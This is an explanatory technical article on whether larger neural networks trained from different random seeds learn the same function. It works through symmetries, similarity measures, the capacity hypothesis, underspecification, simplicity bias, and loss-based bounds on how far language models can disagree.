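# Larger neural networks and convergence toward the same learned function

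## What it means for two networks to learn the same function

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing it through many simple units. Adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices in this process, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training the same architecture twice on the same data with different seeds produces different weights but usually nearly equal test scores. Those scores don't establish whether the two networks compute the same function, or whether larger networks are more likely to do so than smaller ones.

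Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) gave an early statement of the problem in *Convergent Learning*. They trained the same image classifier four times, from different random starts, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The four networks classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. These scores are practically the same, but they don't show whether the networks had learned the same visual features or different sets that work equally well.

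### Weights, outputs and representations

Two networks can be the same in their weights, their outputs, or their internal representations. Networks with the same outputs have the same learned function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained network computes, whatever its weights. A representation is the vector of activations that a layer assigns to an input. Within one architecture, identical weights guarantee identical outputs and representations, but the reverse is not true, as is already clear in a very small network.

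A network with one hidden layer and a single number as output computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $N$ hidden units multiplies the input by its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight $a_j$ and adds them up to produce the output. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number $N$ is the width of the layer. Deeper networks stack such layers. Connecting $N$ units to another $N$ units takes $N^2$ weights, so doubling the width of a deeper network roughly quadruples its parameter count, which is how many adjustable numbers it has. Researchers mostly report the size of language models as a parameter count, while in mathematical work they mostly study networks as the width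 grows.

A network with two hidden units can compute $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Swapping the units, each with all its weights, gives $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The weights are listed in a different order, but the output is the same at every input. A layer of $N$ units has $N!$ such orderings, so ten units allow 3,628,800 arrangements of the weights for the same function.

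Reordering is one of many such symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects others. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. So does flipping the signs of both sets of weights in a tanh network, or reordering the attention heads within a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore a poor test of whether they do the same thing, and it gets worse as layers widen because the number of possible orderings grows very quickly.

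Representations are a harder case because some changes to a network alter them without altering its output. Reordering a layer's units doesn't affect how similar the activations for any two inputs are. But adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero makes that unit's activity part of the representation, while the output stays the same. Scaled-up copies of the unit can then swamp everything else in the layer. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) applies such changes to small ReLU networks for XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It shows that networks can compute exactly the same function while their patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. It also gives examples of different functions with highly correlated patterns. Networks with more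 spare units have more room for such variation.

This proof shows that such weights exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that implement a function removes this freedom.

### Loss and the best possible predictor

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Suppose that only three tokens ever follow the words "She put the cup on the". The second column below gives their true probabilities, and the last two columns give the probabilities that two models have learned.

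| Next token | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| shelf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The standard training objective is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit while a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2. Model A's average loss is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 bits, and the same calculation gives 1.75 bits for Model B.

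A model that output the true probabilities would have an expected loss of 1.5 bits, the lowest any model can achieve. The predictor with the lowest possible expected loss on the data distribution is called the Bayes-optimal predictor, and for next-token prediction it is the true conditional distribution. Its loss is the irreducible loss. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the irreducible loss, here 0.25 bits each for A and B.

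For cross-entropy the excess has an exact form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) expresses a model's expected loss as the irreducible loss plus the KL divergence of its predictions from the true distribution, averaged over contexts.

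Models A and B have the same loss and the same excess loss, but they are different functions. They give the highest probability to different tokens, and the KL divergence between them is 0.25 bits, as large as the divergence of either from the true distribution. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same function. Zero excess loss would be much stronger evidence, because language models that fitted the data distribution perfectly would all coincide, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. It is hard to say how close real models are to zero excess loss, because nobody knows the true distribution of natural text. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use an irreducible loss of about 0.32 nats per byte and repeat their fits for values from 0.26 to 0.33 (a nat,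 the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits).

### Measuring disagreement between outputs

For classifiers, the simplest measure of disagreement is the share of inputs on which two networks choose different labels. The networks' accuracy only loosely limits this share. Suppose two networks each sort the same 100 inputs into two classes with 90% accuracy. If both err on the same ten inputs, they give the same wrong labels and never disagree. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on the twenty inputs that one of them gets wrong, which is the maximum of 20%. Independent errors would produce 18% disagreement on average, close to that maximum.

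*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the general limits on disagreement, which is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Two networks with 99% accuracy cannot disagree on more than 2% of inputs, so if larger networks are more accurate, their maximum possible disagreement falls even when their errors have no more in common than before. Some researchers therefore divide disagreement by the error rate, or report where it falls between the minimum and the maximum.

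Two networks can also choose the same label with very different confidence, as when one gives "table" a probability of 51% and the other gives it 99%. Fehlauer and colleagues compare language models by their full probability distributions rather than by their top choices. They treat the model trained from each seed as a random draw from the models that a given architecture and training procedure could produce, and measure the expected KL divergence per token between two draws.

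Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the predictions of a group of models. The group's spread is the average loss of its members minus the loss of the pooled prediction. Averaging the probabilities of A and B gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, with a loss of about 1.71 bits, so the spread is about 0.04 bits. Averaging the log probabilities instead, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one, gives a spread of about 0.06 bits, which equals the average KL divergence between the pool and its members. Either way, the spread is zero when all members agree, even if they are all wrong in the same way. Two copies of Model A, for example, have zero spread, but each has 0.25 bits of excess loss.

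When the output is a number, such as a price or a temperature, the usual measure of disagreement between two models is the expected squared difference, $D(f_1,f_2)=\mathbb{E}[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2]$. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models trained on independent samples from one distribution. This setting is broader than a change of seed because the two models also see different examples. The paper notes that engineers who replace one model with another call this disagreement churn, while researchers concerned with the fairness of automated decisions call it predictive multiplicity.

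Each of these measures is an average over some set of inputs. Two functions are the same only if they match on every input, but researchers test only a sample. Klabunde and colleagues caution that high agreement may just mean the inputs were easy to classify. Differences tend to show up on inputs unlike the training data.

### Measuring similarity inside the network

Each number in a network's output means the same thing as the number in the same position in another network's output, but hidden units have no such fixed meaning. Li and colleagues matched each hidden unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. One reason they suggest is that one network might use six units to cover a group of features, such as those of human faces, while another uses five, which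 leaves one unit without a partner. Later measures mostly compare whole layers rather than individual units.

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other whose values correlate as strongly as possible over a set of test inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to give a score. Two linearly equivalent representations, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other, get the maximum score of 1. The argument for ignoring such maps is that a following linear layer could undo them. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that, when there are more units than test inputs, any two representations of full rank count as equivalent. A variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which activations vary little.

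Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units altogether. For each network one makes a table of the similarity between every pair of test inputs, usually the inner product of their activation vectors after subtracting the mean. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},$$

where the numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The score runs from 0 to 1, much like a correlation.

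CKA gives weight to all pairs of inputs, including unrelated ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) doubt that it matters whether two networks agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, and they prefer a mutual nearest-neighbor score. This score is the fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbors that the two representations share, averaged over all inputs.

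Stitching tests whether part of one network can use the representation learned by another. A researcher joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small new layer, usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs well, the upper layers can use the lower layers' representation. Information in that representation that the upper layers do not need does not affect the result.

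The measures differ in which changes to a representation they ignore:

| Change to one representation | Canonical correlation | CKA | Nearest neighbors | Stitching, affine layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder units, rotate, or rescale everything equally | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Add the same vector to every activation vector | ignored | ignored | depends on the distance used | ignored |
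| Stretch some directions more than others | ignored | counted | counted if neighbors change | ignored |

Network size can itself distort the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that raw CKA between unrelated representations rises with width when the number of test inputs stays fixed. They prove that in a simple Gaussian model it rises to 1 whatever the true similarity. The nearest-neighbor score has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, about 1% for ten neighbors among a thousand, which does not depend on width. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper networks. To correct for these effects, they repeatedly shuffle how inputs are paired between the two networks, recompute the score each time, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled values.

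One way to test the effect of size is to train several networks of one architecture from different seeds, do the same with a larger version, and check whether the larger networks agree with each other more than the smaller ones do. Huh and colleagues expect that they will, because a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the optimum. Comparing raw weights means little, since a network's neurons can be reordered in many ways without changing its function. Comparing outputs or representations is informative, but agreement could rise with size for one and not the other.

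## The argument from larger hypothesis spaces

An architecture's hypothesis space is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. The capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation. In their drawing, neither of two small spaces contains the best solution, so the networks reach different, worse solutions. Two larger spaces both contain the best solution, and both networks reach it.

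The argument has five premises:

1. The training objective has a best solution, which is the same for all the networks.
2. A larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain this solution or to come close to it.
3. Training finds the best solution in the space.
4. The training data are sufficient to tell the best solution from the others.
5. Networks that compute the same function also have similar representations.

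Huh and colleagues say openly that they assume an optimum exists and that their conclusion depends on sufficient data and better optimization. Premises 1 to 4 would be enough to show that larger networks tend to learn the same function. Premise 5 extends the conclusion to what happens inside the networks.

### Whether the networks share an optimum

Next-token prediction has a best function, the Bayes-optimal predictor, but it is unique only on contexts that can occur in the data. The loss does not constrain what a model outputs on other contexts, so two optimal models could still differ there.

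It is harder to show that a best representation exists. Huh and colleagues derive one for an idealized group of networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. At the optimum, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than they would by chance. This fixes how similar the representations of any two inputs are, though rotating all the vectors together leaves those similarities unchanged. The derivation requires every observation to preserve all the information about the underlying event. Photographs and sentences don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", a sentence whose meaning is hard to convey in a photograph.

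The XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues show that premise 5 fails as a general rule. Huh and colleagues accept that a network with a million parameters might represent a dog quite differently from one with a billion, even if both give the same answers on the training data. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), whether measured similarity rises with size also depends on the criterion. The rest of the argument is about functions.

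### How a larger space removes disagreement

Suppose that the inputs $x$ are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the target is $y=x+x^2$. Family A contains all functions of the form $a+bx$, and family B all functions of the form $a+bx^2$. With unlimited data, minimizing the mean squared error gives

$$f_A(x)=x+\tfrac13,\qquad f_B(x)=x^2.$$

Family A contains only straight lines, so the best it can do with $x^2$ is to replace it with its average, 1/3. Family B contains only functions that are symmetric about zero, so it has no use for the $x$ term. The mean squared difference between the two learned functions is

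$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\left(x+\tfrac13-x^2\right)^2dx=\frac13+\frac4{45}=\frac{19}{45}\approx0.42.$$

The 1/3 is family B's error and the 4/45 is family A's. The larger family $a+bx+cx^2$ includes the target $x+x^2$, so if both architectures grew to include that family, both would learn the target and no longer disagree.

Adding terms does not always help. If family A gained $x^3$, $x^5$ and every other odd power, it would still learn $x+\frac13$, because no combination of odd powers and a constant can reduce the remaining error. Widening a neural network avoids this problem, because with enough units a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. A wider layer can also compute everything a narrower one can, since the extra units can have outgoing weights of zero. Premise 2 is therefore sound for networks that grow in width.

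The argument from larger hypothesis spaces covers approximation error but not estimation error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines approximation error as the lowest expected loss of any function in the space, and estimation error as the amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds it. A space that contains another has an approximation error no higher than the other's. Estimation error depends on the data and the training, and in the classical theory the guarantees against it weaken as the space grows.

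### Why two runs of one architecture differ

Two runs within family A already learn the same function, even though its excess loss is 4/45. The mean squared error is convex in $a$ and $b$ with a single minimum, so gradient descent in small steps reaches $x+\frac13$ from any start. Small capacity can explain why different architectures disagree, but disagreement between seeds of one architecture needs a further cause. The loss might have several minima, or the data might not determine the function.

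A very small network shows how the loss can have several minima. Let the target be $|x|$, and let the network be the sum of $N$ units $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jx)$. Training adjusts only the weights $w_j$, which start at small random values. A unit with a positive weight responds only to positive inputs, and gradient descent in small steps never changes a weight's sign. With one unit, half the seeds lead to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the other half to $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Both functions have a loss of 1/6, and the mean squared difference between them is 1/3.

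Two units can represent $|x|$ exactly, but training finds it only if they start with opposite signs, which happens half the time. With ten units, the chance that all of them start with the same sign is 1 in 512, so almost every run learns $|x|$. The hypothesis space is the same with ten units as with two. The extra units make the runs agree by making training more reliable, which is not the mechanism the capacity hypothesis proposes.

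Premise 3 can also fail badly. A parity function computes whether the number of ones among $k$ chosen input bits is odd. About $k$ hidden units are enough to represent it, but training may not find it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that training one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on fixed parities fails, with guarantees exponential in $k$. But it also cites a 2024 result in which two-layer networks learned parities of a few bits using a variant of gradient descent that uses only the gradients' signs. Whether training finds the optimum depends on the task and the algorithm as well as on size.

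### Many functions that fit the same data

Premise 4 is where a larger space can work against agreement, because it also contains more functions that fit a finite training set equally well. Take three examples of the target $x+x^2$, at $x=-1$, $0$ and $1$, where $y$ is 0, 0 and 2. Only one quadratic passes through all three points. Among cubics, every function of the form

$$f_c(x)=x+x^2+c\,(x^3-x)$$

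does so, whatever the value of $c$, because $x^3-x$ is zero at each of the three inputs. At $x=0.5$ the target is 0.75, but the cubic with $c=10$ gives −3 and the one with $c=-10$ gives 4.5. A polynomial of degree nine has seven free coefficients of this kind.

Different seeds lead to different cubics. The terms $x$ and $x^3$ are equal at all three training inputs, so gradient descent always changes their coefficients by the same amount, and training preserves any initial difference between the two coefficients. If the initial coefficients are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared difference between two trained cubics is 8/105 on average, or about 0.08. Both cubics have zero training loss, and the space contains the target. Quadratics fitted to the same points would not differ from each other, so in this case the larger space produces more disagreement.

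Fresh data would immediately rule out the wilder cubics. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a harder problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well even on held-out data from the training distribution.

One of their examples is a simulated epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a duration of ten days fits as well as a rate of 0.7 with a duration of two, since both give growth of 0.2 per day. In the simulations, parameters that fitted the early data identically gave forecasts of the peak that differed by orders of magnitude.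 The hypothesis space is tiny and contains the true model, so later data would help but more capacity would not.

D'Amour and colleagues also analyzed a one-hidden-layer network that trains only its outgoing weights and leaves the incoming ones random. They let the number of units, the number of examples and the input dimension grow together in fixed proportions. In this limit, two networks with independent random weights have indistinguishable test errors, but their functions differ nearly as much as those errors allow. A small input shift chosen to harm one network roughly tripled its error and hardly affected the other. In this model, widening the networks does not make their functions agree when the data grow only in proportion to the width.

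Their experiments with image classifiers compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network of the same type. The test sets were ImageNet and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The last column gives the share of images on which two copies chose different labels, averaged over pairs.

| Network | Test images | Average error | Disagreement |
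|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Copies of the larger network, BiT, disagreed with each other less than copies of the smaller one, even relative to their error. The ratio of disagreement to error fell from 0.66 to 0.46 on ImageNet and from 0.69 to 0.53 on ObjectNet. This fits the capacity hypothesis but is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, differed only in the last stage of training, and had been pretrained on a much larger collection of images.

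More recent work confirms that equally accurate networks can still differ considerably in their predictions. Researchers call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each of several settings. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy was about 86% to 87% and varied by half a percentage point or less between runs. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the Rashomon set chose different labels. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, the share was typically below 20%. These figures overstate how much a typical pair disagrees, because an image counts even if only one of as many as 100 networks labels it differently. On tabular data, different initial weights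 caused more disagreement than a different order of the training examples.

Some of this disagreement is a sign that the models are not yet optimal. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, build on the principle that when two models disagree substantially over a region of inputs, at least one must be suboptimal there. They used held-out labels to find the worse model in each such region and corrected its predicted probabilities. On several two-class problems, this often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. More data can therefore settle many disagreements about probabilities on familiar inputs, but not on inputs unlike any in the data, because there are no labels for them.

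### The preference for simple functions

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have more ways to fit the same data, but they also hypothesize that deep networks are biased toward simple fits and that this bias gets stronger with size. If so, separate runs would end up at the same simple function even though many others fit. With limited data, the capacity hypothesis depends on something like this bias, because otherwise a larger space would only increase the number of functions each seed could end up at.

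Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how such a preference can work in a polynomial $\sum_j w_jx^j$ of high degree. The training loss includes a penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

which makes high powers more expensive than low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the model prefers the line, although it could fit them in many other ways. Wilson tested a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty of this kind on three problems with varying amounts of data. It did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15.

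Ordinary gradient descent can have a preference without an explicit penalty. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a proof that in linear regression with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent selects the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients if the coefficients start at zero. All runs then learn the same function, but it may be the wrong one, as in the example of the three training points above. The table compares two preferences among the polynomials that fit those points exactly. The target at $x=0.5$ is 0.75.

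| Degree | Smallest possible sum of squared coefficients | Value at 0.5 of that fit | Value at 0.5 of the fit with the lowest penalty, $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Preferring small coefficients and penalizing high powers each select exactly one polynomial at each degree, so either would remove disagreement between seeds. But as the degree rises, the fit with the smallest coefficients moves away from the target, even though it becomes simpler when measured by coefficient size. The penalty on high powers works well because this target has only low powers.

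Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general form of this objection. If one space contains another, the simplest fit in the larger space is at least as simple as the simplest fit in the smaller one. Concluding that it is also more accurate requires assuming that the chosen kind of simplicity suits the problem. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with accuracy on new data, and which functions count as simple depends on how one describes them. Agreement between seeds requires less, because the preference for simplicity only has to pick out one function. But it can fail to do even that. In the network for $|x|$ with one unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are mirror images and equally simple, so which one the network learns depends on the seed.

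There is good evidence that real networks have some preference of this kind. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review studies in which random weights produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones. In their own experiments, they separate this effect of the architecture from the effect of gradient descent. They used small image classifiers with weights restricted to +1 or −1, estimated the test accuracy of a typical network among all those that fit the training set perfectly, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

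With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical function that fit the images in the basic architecture was 28.5% accurate, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. When data are scarce, many functions of widely varying quality fit the data, and gradient descent reliably finds unusually good ones. With more data, the functions that fit become more similar in accuracy, so the choice among them generally matters less. This supports the reply to the polynomial objection, but only indirectly, because the experiments compared the functions' accuracy and not the functions themselves.

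Evidence that the preference strengthens with size is mixed. In the same experiments, doubling the width of the main hidden layer raised the accuracy of the typical fit in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that with few training examples, extra width improved accuracy on new data, but only through gradient descent. Extra depth reduced accuracy in both randomly drawn and trained networks. The effect of size may therefore depend on whether width or depth increases.

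Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, provide more direct evidence of agreement. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same noise. They take this as a strong indication that the architectures are biased toward similar functions. This compares architectures rather than sizes, but it shows that different hypothesis spaces can lead to nearly the same learned function on a realistic task.

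The function a network learns can also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a function and of the data given that function. A more complicated function takes longer to describe, so it is favored only when there are enough examples for it to shorten the description of the data by more than that extra length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grew, as predicted. Two networks trained on the same small data set could therefore learn the same shortcut while both remain far from the Bayes-optimal predictor.

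## How low loss forces language models to agree

The argument from larger hypothesis spaces depends on how training chooses among the functions that fit the data. A more direct argument for language models needs no assumption about size or simplicity. A model's loss on fresh text limits how far its predictions can be from the true distribution, and two models close to the true distribution must be close to each other. Larger models usually have lower loss, so the limit on their disagreement is tighter. How much agreement this guarantees today depends on how close current models are to optimal, which is hard to establish.

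### From excess loss to a bound on disagreement

Let $p_x$ be the true distribution of the next token after a context $x$, and $q_x$ the model's prediction. The model's excess loss $\varepsilon$ equals its average KL divergence from the true distribution, $\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)]$.

KL divergence is awkward for comparing two models through the truth, because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Two models can each have a small divergence from the true distribution and a very large one from each other. Total variation distance does obey the inequality. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,

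$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|,$$

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of tokens. It also limits practical consequences. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), a paper on translating messages between artificial agents, uses the fact that replacing $p$ by $q$ changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most this distance.

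Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. With KL divergence in nats,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The proof is short. Sort the tokens into two groups, those to which $p$ gives more probability than $q$ and all the others, and treat each group as a single outcome. This leaves the total variation distance unchanged and can only lower the KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. If the first outcome has probability $a$ under $p$ and $b$ under $q$, the distance is $|a-b|$. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}-2(a-b)^2$ with respect to $b$ is

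$$(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right).$$

The second factor is never negative, because $b(1-b)$ is at most 1/4. So the difference, which is zero at $b=a$, never decreases as $b$ moves away from $a$ in either direction, which proves the inequality.

This holds for each context separately. To average over contexts, one uses the fact that the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). A model's average distance from the true distribution is therefore at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. For two models with excess losses $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the triangle inequality then gives

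$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(q_{1,x},q_{2,x})\big]\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}.$$

If both have the same excess loss $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

In the cup example, models A and B each have an excess loss of 0.25 bits, or 0.173 nats, so the bound on their distance is 0.59. The actual distance is 0.25. The bound can be much tighter. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one model gives the first token 60% while the other gives it 40%. Each model has an excess loss of 0.0204 nats, so the bound is 0.202, and the actual distance is 0.2. *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (2026) describes Pinsker's inequality as the sharp conversion from excess loss to total variation. When the excess loss is small, no bound based on the loss alone can be much tighter.

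A small distance does not ensure that two models rank the same token first. If one gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the distance is 0.02 but their top-ranked tokens differ. The bound also applies only to outputs, and two models with low loss can still have dissimilar representations.

### How close current models are to the irreducible loss

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. From the losses of several hundred smaller models they fitted the formula

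$$L=E+\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is an estimate of the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the excess loss due to limited size and limited data. For Chinchilla these terms add up to about 0.25 nats per token. Two models of this quality are therefore only guaranteed to be within 0.70 of each other, where 1 is the largest possible distance.

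In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the same formula to data that other researchers had extracted from the original paper. With their constants, the excess is about 0.16 nats and the bound is 0.56. About half of that excess comes from limited data. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same number of tokens would have an excess of 0.07 nats and a bound of 0.39, so size alone cannot force agreement if the data stay fixed. These figures are approximate because the formula fits poorly. Separate curves for each model size had about a sixth of its squared error.

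Newer models come closer to the irreducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of several large open models on educational web text, with at most 512 bytes of context. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.638 bits per byte. They estimated the irreducible loss at 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from the losses of released models. The excess loss of Kimi-K2-Base is then 0.044 bits, or 0.031 nats, per byte, and two models with this loss can differ by at most 0.25 per byte on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682 bits per byte under the same conditions, so it and Kimi-K2-Base can differ by at most 0.30.

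The bound of 0.25 is per byte, so it can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's 0.70, which is per token. A token contains four to five characters on average, and the excess losses of its bytes add up. At 4.5 bytes per token, Kimi-K2-Base has an excess loss of about 0.14 nats per token, which gives a bound of 0.53, only slightly lower than the 0.56 from the new fit for Chinchilla. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different test texts and context lengths, but it gives no sign that the guarantee per token has become much stronger since 2022.

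The bound is also very sensitive to the assumed irreducible loss. The table shows this for two models with the loss of Kimi-K2-Base.

| Assumed irreducible loss, bits per byte | Excess loss, bits per byte | Bound on distance per byte | Bound per token of 4.5 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.638 (the model's own loss) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.593 (the working estimate) | 0.044 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.534 (a tenth lower) | 0.104 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
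| 0 | 0.638 | 0.94 | none below 1 |

An error of 10% in the estimate of the irreducible loss would not be unusual. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which fits formulas of this kind to models of text and images, marks a 10% band around its own estimate when it tests how much its results depend on that value. The loss of Kimi-K2-Base is less than 8% above the working estimate, so a 10% error would be larger than the model's entire estimated excess loss.

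To guarantee an average distance of at most 0.1 per byte, two models would each need an excess loss of no more than 0.005 nats per byte, about a sixth of the estimate for Kimi-K2-Base. A distance of 0.1 per token would require an excess about 28 times smaller than the estimate. On recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the excess loss of public model families falls as a power of the parameter count, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. The bound depends on the square root of the excess, so its exponent is half as large, and ten times as many parameters lower the guaranteed distance by only 20% to 30%. If the trends continued, cutting the excess to a sixth would take between 300 and 13,000 times as many parameters. In some of these families the larger models were also trained on more data, so the improvement isn't due to size alone.

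All of these numbers are upper limits. Models may agree much better than their losses require, as measured divergences between seeds show.

### Why the irreducible loss is uncertain

A model's measured loss is an upper bound on the irreducible loss. Guaranteeing that models agree requires evidence that the irreducible loss is not much lower than the measured loss, and measuring more models cannot provide that. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody can compute the excess, the gap between the two, from the corpus alone, because a surprising word may reflect either a poor model or a writer's free choice. Researchers therefore estimate the excess by extrapolation.

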